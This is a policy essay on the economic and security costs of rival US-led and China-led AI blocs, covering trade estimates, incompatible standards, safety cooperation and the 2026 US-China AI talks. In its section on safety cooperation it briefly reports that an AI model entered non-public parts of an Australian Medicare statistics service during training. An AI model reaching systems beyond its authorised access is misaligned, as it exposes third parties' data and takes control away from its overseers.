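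In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The sample was mostly middle- and high-income countries, and trusting a regulator is different from buying its companies' products. Still, the results give little reason to think that the public wants to join either the American or the Chinese bloc.

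Officials and specialists are similarly cautious. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. His government had given up a lot of Chinese hardware by then, but he still thought it "too early to tell" what the cut-off of Anthropic's models would mean. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". His forecast is about purchases and would apply to Pax Silica members as much as to anyone else.

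### Division by layer

| Layer | Main suppliers to third countries | Does use follow membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Chinese refiners | No. Members of both coalitions depend on China |
| Chips | Nvidia | No. American licences matter more |
| Cloud and data centres | American companies, then Chinese | Unclear. Many countries host both |
| Open-weight models | Chinese and American developers | Unknown. Downloads are not sorted by destination |
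| Chatbots | American companies, except where they are absent | Only in a few countries under US sanctions |

A small group of countries, including Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba, comes closest to forming a bloc in the technology it uses, because people there rely heavily on Chinese AI. American restrictions did more to create this group than any demand from Beijing. Elsewhere, most countries depend on China for refined minerals and on the United States for chips, whatever agreements they have signed.

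Emily Weinstein, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios that this could change if poorer countries adopt Chinese models together with Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. She called this a "Huawei model on steroids". The risk is plausible for countries that buy a whole data centre from Huawei, but much smaller for a company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, because it can replace the model and keep everything else.

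### How to measure a bloc

A good test would track countries before and after they join WAICO and compare them with similar countries that don't join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models' share of AI use in member countries rises from 10 percent before joining to 20 percent two years after, while the share in the other countries rises from 6 to 15 percent. Membership would then explain at most about one point of the members' ten-point rise, because the share rose nine points in countries that didn't join. If the share in those countries had stayed at 6 percent, the case for a bloc would be much stronger.

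No public dataset yet allows a comparison between the technology countries use and their memberships. The comparison would need figures on tokens or computing time by country and by model, including models on private servers. Cloud companies have some of this information and could publish it without naming customers.

Trade in hardware may become easier to follow. In July the State Department offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three agreements to build a system that tracks the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals, according to Tanner and colleagues. The system will start with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other Pax Silica members may join later. If it works, American officials could see how much Chinese equipment still reaches their partners, though they may not share the results.

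Government tenders would be the best evidence, because they record the offers that a country turned down. A ministry that buys American AI because it is better or cheaper isn't necessarily taking a side. But if ministries across Pax Silica began rejecting Chinese bids that were cheaper and equally good, and ministries in WAICO's member countries did the same with American bids, their governments would be paying more to stay on one side.

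## The costs and dangers of divided AI ecosystems

AI blocs would directly raise costs for ministries that turned down cheaper, equally good bids from the other side. Other harms would be harder to see. Economists can estimate some of them from trade data, but warnings about the gravest, such as a war over Taiwan, rest on arguments that nobody can test in advance.

| Rank by evidence | Risk | Why it ranks there |
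|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic loss | Trade models support it, and factories have already stopped for lack of parts |
| 2 | Incompatible standards | Engineers and lawyers already deal with them, though the costs look modest |
| 3 | Poorer states fall behind | The gap is real, but it has other causes too |
| 4 | Weaker safety cooperation | Legal barriers exist, yet Washington and Beijing are talking |
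| 5 | Racing | The case is mostly theoretical |
| 6 | A crisis over Taiwan or minerals | The historical precedents are few and loose |

### How economists estimate the loss

To estimate the cost of decoupling, economists build a model of the world economy, sort countries into blocs, and make trade between the blocs expensive or impossible. Firms in the model then turn to suppliers that charge more or offer worse products. In models that include the spread of technology, firms also learn less from foreign firms, which makes them less productive. The estimated cost is the difference between incomes in the divided economy and incomes if trade had continued as before.

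The cost of decoupling depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. In a large family of trade models, a country that spends a share λ of its budget on its own products would lose 1 − λ^(1/ε) of its real income if all foreign trade stopped, where ε measures how readily buyers switch. With λ at 0.8, the loss is about 4 percent if ε is 5 and 20 percent if ε is 1. Switching is hardest just after a break, so *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, a European Central Bank working paper by Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier, covers short-run costs as well as long-run ones.

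The most relevant work is from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Mano and colleagues, 2021) varied which technology hubs start the split and whether other countries must side with the hub they trade with most. Every hub had losses in every scenario, and the losses were largest when other countries had to pick a side. The State Department's draft letter points towards that last scenario. Air Freight News' *IMF's Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP* reported an IMF estimate that technological fragmentation would cost many countries about 5 percent of GDP, roughly ten times the cost of the US-China tariffs.

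IMF staff in 2023 and the World Economic Forum's *Deepening Divides* (2026) gave broader estimates. Daily Sabah reported the IMF staff estimates, and Il Sole 24 Ore and Asianet Newsable summarised *Deepening Divides*.

| Source | Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| IMF staff | Limited fragmentation | 0.2% of world output |
| IMF staff | Severe fragmentation | Up to 7% of world output |
| IMF staff | Technology decouples too | 8–12% in some countries |
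| World Economic Forum | Main scenario | $213–307 billion a year, or 0.2–0.3% of world output |
| World Economic Forum | Severe escalation | 6.4% of world output |
| World Economic Forum | Extreme scenario, unaligned countries | 10.7% |

The highest estimate of the effect on world output is 35 times the lowest, mostly because the scenarios differ in how much trade stops, so an average would mean little. These estimates also cover trade or finance in general, and AI is only part of either.

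A bloc could still do a lot of damage by slowing the spread of AI. *AI meets trade* (2026), which models OECD and G20 economies, estimates that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade, depending on the country. That compounds to between 1 and 10 percent of income by the end of the decade. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain from cheaper imports, but they need strong adoption at home to stay competitive. A country could therefore lose several percent of its income to delays in adopting AI, even if no shipments were blocked.

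Economists disagree about who would lose most. IMF staff thought emerging and low-income economies were most at risk because they would learn less from foreign technology, according to RTTNews. The World Economic Forum's figure for unaligned countries is consistent with that. But in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that "connectors", economies that keep trade and technology links with several partners, can be better off than if the world had not fragmented. They gain by picking up business that rivals no longer do with each other.

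There is some evidence for this outside AI. *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2025) found that foreign investment is splitting along political lines but also moving to connector countries. *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) sorted countries by how their trade costs with the United States and China changed between 2015 and 2023, and found that about half belonged to neither bloc. But connector countries do well only while each power lets them trade with the other, so a demand for exclusivity would end the arrangement they profit from.

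### What insurance against a cut-off is worth

The best objection to these estimates is that they compare a divided world with one where trade runs smoothly. Without blocs, suppliers might keep threatening to cut each other off, as China did with magnets and Washington did with frontier models. Some of the cost of decoupling would then pay for protection against such cutoffs, a benefit the estimates leave out.

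How much protection against a supply cut-off is worth buying depends on its price. In an invented example, a cut-off would cost a country 10 percent of its income for one year, and complete self-sufficiency would cost 2 percent every year. Self-sufficiency is then worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 20 percent. If a stockpile and a second supplier cost 0.2 percent a year and halve the damage, they are worthwhile once the chance is above 4 percent. A stockpile would have helped the carmakers that ran out of magnets in 2025, but few of them would have wanted to own a rare-earth mine.

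Joining a bloc is an odd way for a third country to protect itself, because it removes one dangerous supplier but makes the country more dependent on the other. The argument that blocs offer protection is much stronger for the United States and China themselves.

### Which parts of AI can become incompatible

Two AI ecosystems would drift apart faster in some places than in others.

| Part of the system | What can diverge | What usually carries over |
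|---|---|---|
| Chip software | Low-level code written for one maker's chips | Model designs and general-purpose code |
| Models | Number formats that only some chips handle | The parameters themselves |
| Safety tests | Which answers count as a failure | Tests of coding, mathematics and hacking |
| Data | Health, location and other personal records | Public text |
| Procurement certificates | Rules about who made the system | Technical documentation |

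Programmers mostly write AI models in general-purpose tools such as PyTorch, which call low-level code made for particular chips: CUDA for Nvidia's and CANN for Huawei's. They can move an ordinary model between the two without much trouble, but they have to rewrite anything tuned for one chip.

Converting a model to run on Huawei's chips can increase the hardware it needs. DeepSeek's R1 stores its parameters in a one-byte format and fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200s. Huawei's Ascend 910B does not natively support that format, and converting the parameters to a two-byte format doubles the memory they need, to 1,342 gigabytes. A server with eight 910Bs has 512 gigabytes, so the model needs at least three servers. Engineers can fit it on two by using a different one-byte format, but they then have to check that its answers have not become worse.

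Training is harder to move to different chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. Yet customers can often switch from OpenAI's online service to DeepSeek's in minutes by changing the web address, password and model name, because DeepSeek's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

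Conflicting rules may be harder to overcome than technical incompatibilities. A 2024 Chinese standard calls for developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, including threats to national unity. Since July 2025, American federal agencies have had orders to buy ideologically neutral models. A model trained to give Beijing's answer about Taiwan could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one, and better engineering would not resolve the conflict. Both governments also restrict transfers of health records on more than about 10,000 people, which makes it difficult to train a medical model on data from both American and Chinese patients. The American export programme goes further and excludes models because their developers are Chinese.

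Small companies would suffer most from two sets of rules. An IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI specialists warns that complex regulation can favour dominant firms, which can absorb the cost of complying (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent. China promoted its own 3G standard, and partly for that reason the country's biggest operator could not offer an official iPhone until 2014. By 5G, Chinese and Western companies had settled on one global standard because they wanted to sell phones worldwide. Xi called for shared technical standards again in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But 5G converged while Huawei could still buy American chips and hope to sell in most of the world,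 and companies that expect to be excluded have less reason to agree on shared standards.

### Two bidders for poorer countries

Poorer countries could fall behind in AI even if no blocs form. The World Bank (2026) warned that economies without the necessary power, networks and institutions risk missing out on the gains from AI. Growth figures already show a gap. South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The outlook for low-income countries with little exposure to AI worsened.

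Blocs would add to this if poor countries lost access to the better or cheaper technology on the other side. A clinic might have to give up a free Chinese model for an American subscription, or wait years for Chinese chips that match Nvidia's. The government would also have no other supplier to switch to when its own raised prices.

However, two rivals may bid for a country that a monopolist would ignore. If a partnership is worth 8 to Washington and 6 to Beijing, a government that bargains well can push Washington's offer up to about 6, since Beijing would offer that much. Once the government signs an exclusive deal with Washington, Beijing stops bidding and Washington's next offer may be much lower. A country whose partnership is worth only 0.5 to either power can get at most 0.5.

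The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found this kind of bidding in foreign aid. In a 2006 study of the UN Security Council, they estimated that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 percent while it held one of the council's temporary seats, and that the effect was larger in years of major diplomatic events. The extra aid disappeared when the country left the council. If AI partnerships work the same way, countries should seek lasting benefits, such as power lines and trained engineers, and keep both bidders interested for as long as possible.

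IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) describes Xi's speech as presenting China's offer as help for nations that others have locked out of the AI economy. That is good marketing, and the 5,000 training places are a real benefit. But Kazakhstan, which has uranium, gets multi-billion-dollar deals from both China and the United States, while countries without such assets mostly get training courses. The rivalry seems likely to benefit countries in the middle and hurt the poorest, which would lose access to AI.

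### How blocs could obstruct work on AI safety

Governments might want to test each other's models, warn each other about accidents, or check that nobody is breaking an agreed limit. Blocs could make each of these harder in a different way.

Testers need access to a model, preferably before its release. Export controls can make that access illegal, as the June 2026 order briefly did for British citizens, even though Britain's AI security institute had helped test Fable 5. American officials could examine DeepSeek's models only because anyone can download them. If Beijing restricts such releases, those officials will have to ask for access.

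Warning a rival about an AI accident reveals information about the model and the systems it entered. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's systems instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack.

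Inspectors checking a limit on AI training would need to know roughly where the world's big clusters of chips are. This is easier while one company in Taiwan makes most advanced chips and keeps sales records. Chips that China makes for itself because it cannot buy them abroad do not appear in those records. Denying China chips may slow its AI development now but make a future agreement harder to verify.

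Division into rival blocs need not by itself prevent verification. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union led blocs far more hostile than today's, yet under a 1987 treaty they let each other's inspectors into missile sites. Needing agreement from only two governments may even have helped. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, however, because a model can be copied onto a disk.

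### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments also talked throughout 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to resume official talks on AI but left chip controls off the agenda, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The agreement was thin, and when CSIS wrote about the summit the following week, only China had announced a dialogue. Lizzi Lee explained in the DigiChina forum that Anthropic's Mythos had made the subject more urgent in Beijing, although officials there had first dismissed the model as hype.

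The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement called it AI.

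Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither. By mid-November the two governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident, or what either should do after a warning. Without shared criteria, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

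Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also told the summit that he opposed global rules that would control or stifle AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action and that competition would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

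By early December, there was no public evidence that the two governments had held the November round. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These talks survived new chip controls announced three days before a summit, which is good evidence that rivals can keep a conversation going. But they have not publicly produced a joint test, a definition or an exchanged warning, so they are poor evidence that the conversation makes AI safer. They also don't show what would happen between fully formed blocs. Washington was still licensing H200s for China in November, so both governments had plenty to lose by walking out. Third countries have no seat at these talks, even though the next accident may well happen on their computers.

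### Why leaders might cut safety margins

An AI race could lead each power to skip safety work for fear that the other will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this risk. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

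In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by Δ. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if its rival does, so e measures enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing safety slightly below s − Δ. This is worthwhile when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), that is, when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e.

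| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

This formula supports arguments both for and against blocs. Blocs may raise enmity, which makes the leader less careful. But denying chips to the rival may lengthen the lead, and a long enough lead lets the leader be as careful as it likes. AsiaOne reported that Bessent made a related argument in November, saying American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under the formula, a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves safety unchanged.

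The model makes strong assumptions: there is one prize and one winner, safety always slows development, and nobody can make an agreement. In practice, customers also pay for reliable models, and companies that skip testing can lose business. The argument for a secure lead works only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, but the American lead belongs to several companies that compete with each other. If DeepSeek were six months behind OpenAI but Google were only two weeks behind, OpenAI could hardly pause for six months.

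Real-world evidence is scarce and mixed. Trump's opposition to strict rules fits the racing model, but he might oppose them even if the United States had no rival. A government that cared only about winning would not have issued the June 2026 order against two leading American AI models.

### Taiwan and minerals

Denying China chips could also make a war over Taiwan more likely. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would now hurt Chinese companies as well as American ones. If China can buy less from those factories, it has less to lose from their destruction and might gain more by depriving the United States of them. Selling China the H200 would instead give it more to lose. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the sales would tie Chinese AI more closely to supply chains running through Taiwan, and suggested that this may make Beijing more reluctant to accept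 the chips. He also called Taiwan's economic success its best defence.

People who argue that chip controls could provoke China to attack Taiwan often cite the US oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan got roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and within months of the cutoff it attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. One important weakness in the comparison is that Japan could pump the oil it captured, while an army that captured TSMC's factories could not run them for long without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese engineers. Japan was also already at war in China, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, so chip controls are at most one consideration among many.

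Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that the war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, so even a small effect on its likelihood would matter. If AI rivalry raised the yearly chance of war by two percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.2 percent of world output a year, about as much as the low end of the World Economic Forum's main scenario. The true effect is unknown and could be much smaller than two points, or even negative.

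Dependence on foreign minerals looks less likely to lead to fighting than dependence on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, because countries can open new mines but no other supplier can yet replace Taiwan. When Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat in 2010, Japan funded an Australian mining company's expansion and recycled more. The process was slow and expensive, but it cut Japan's dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade.
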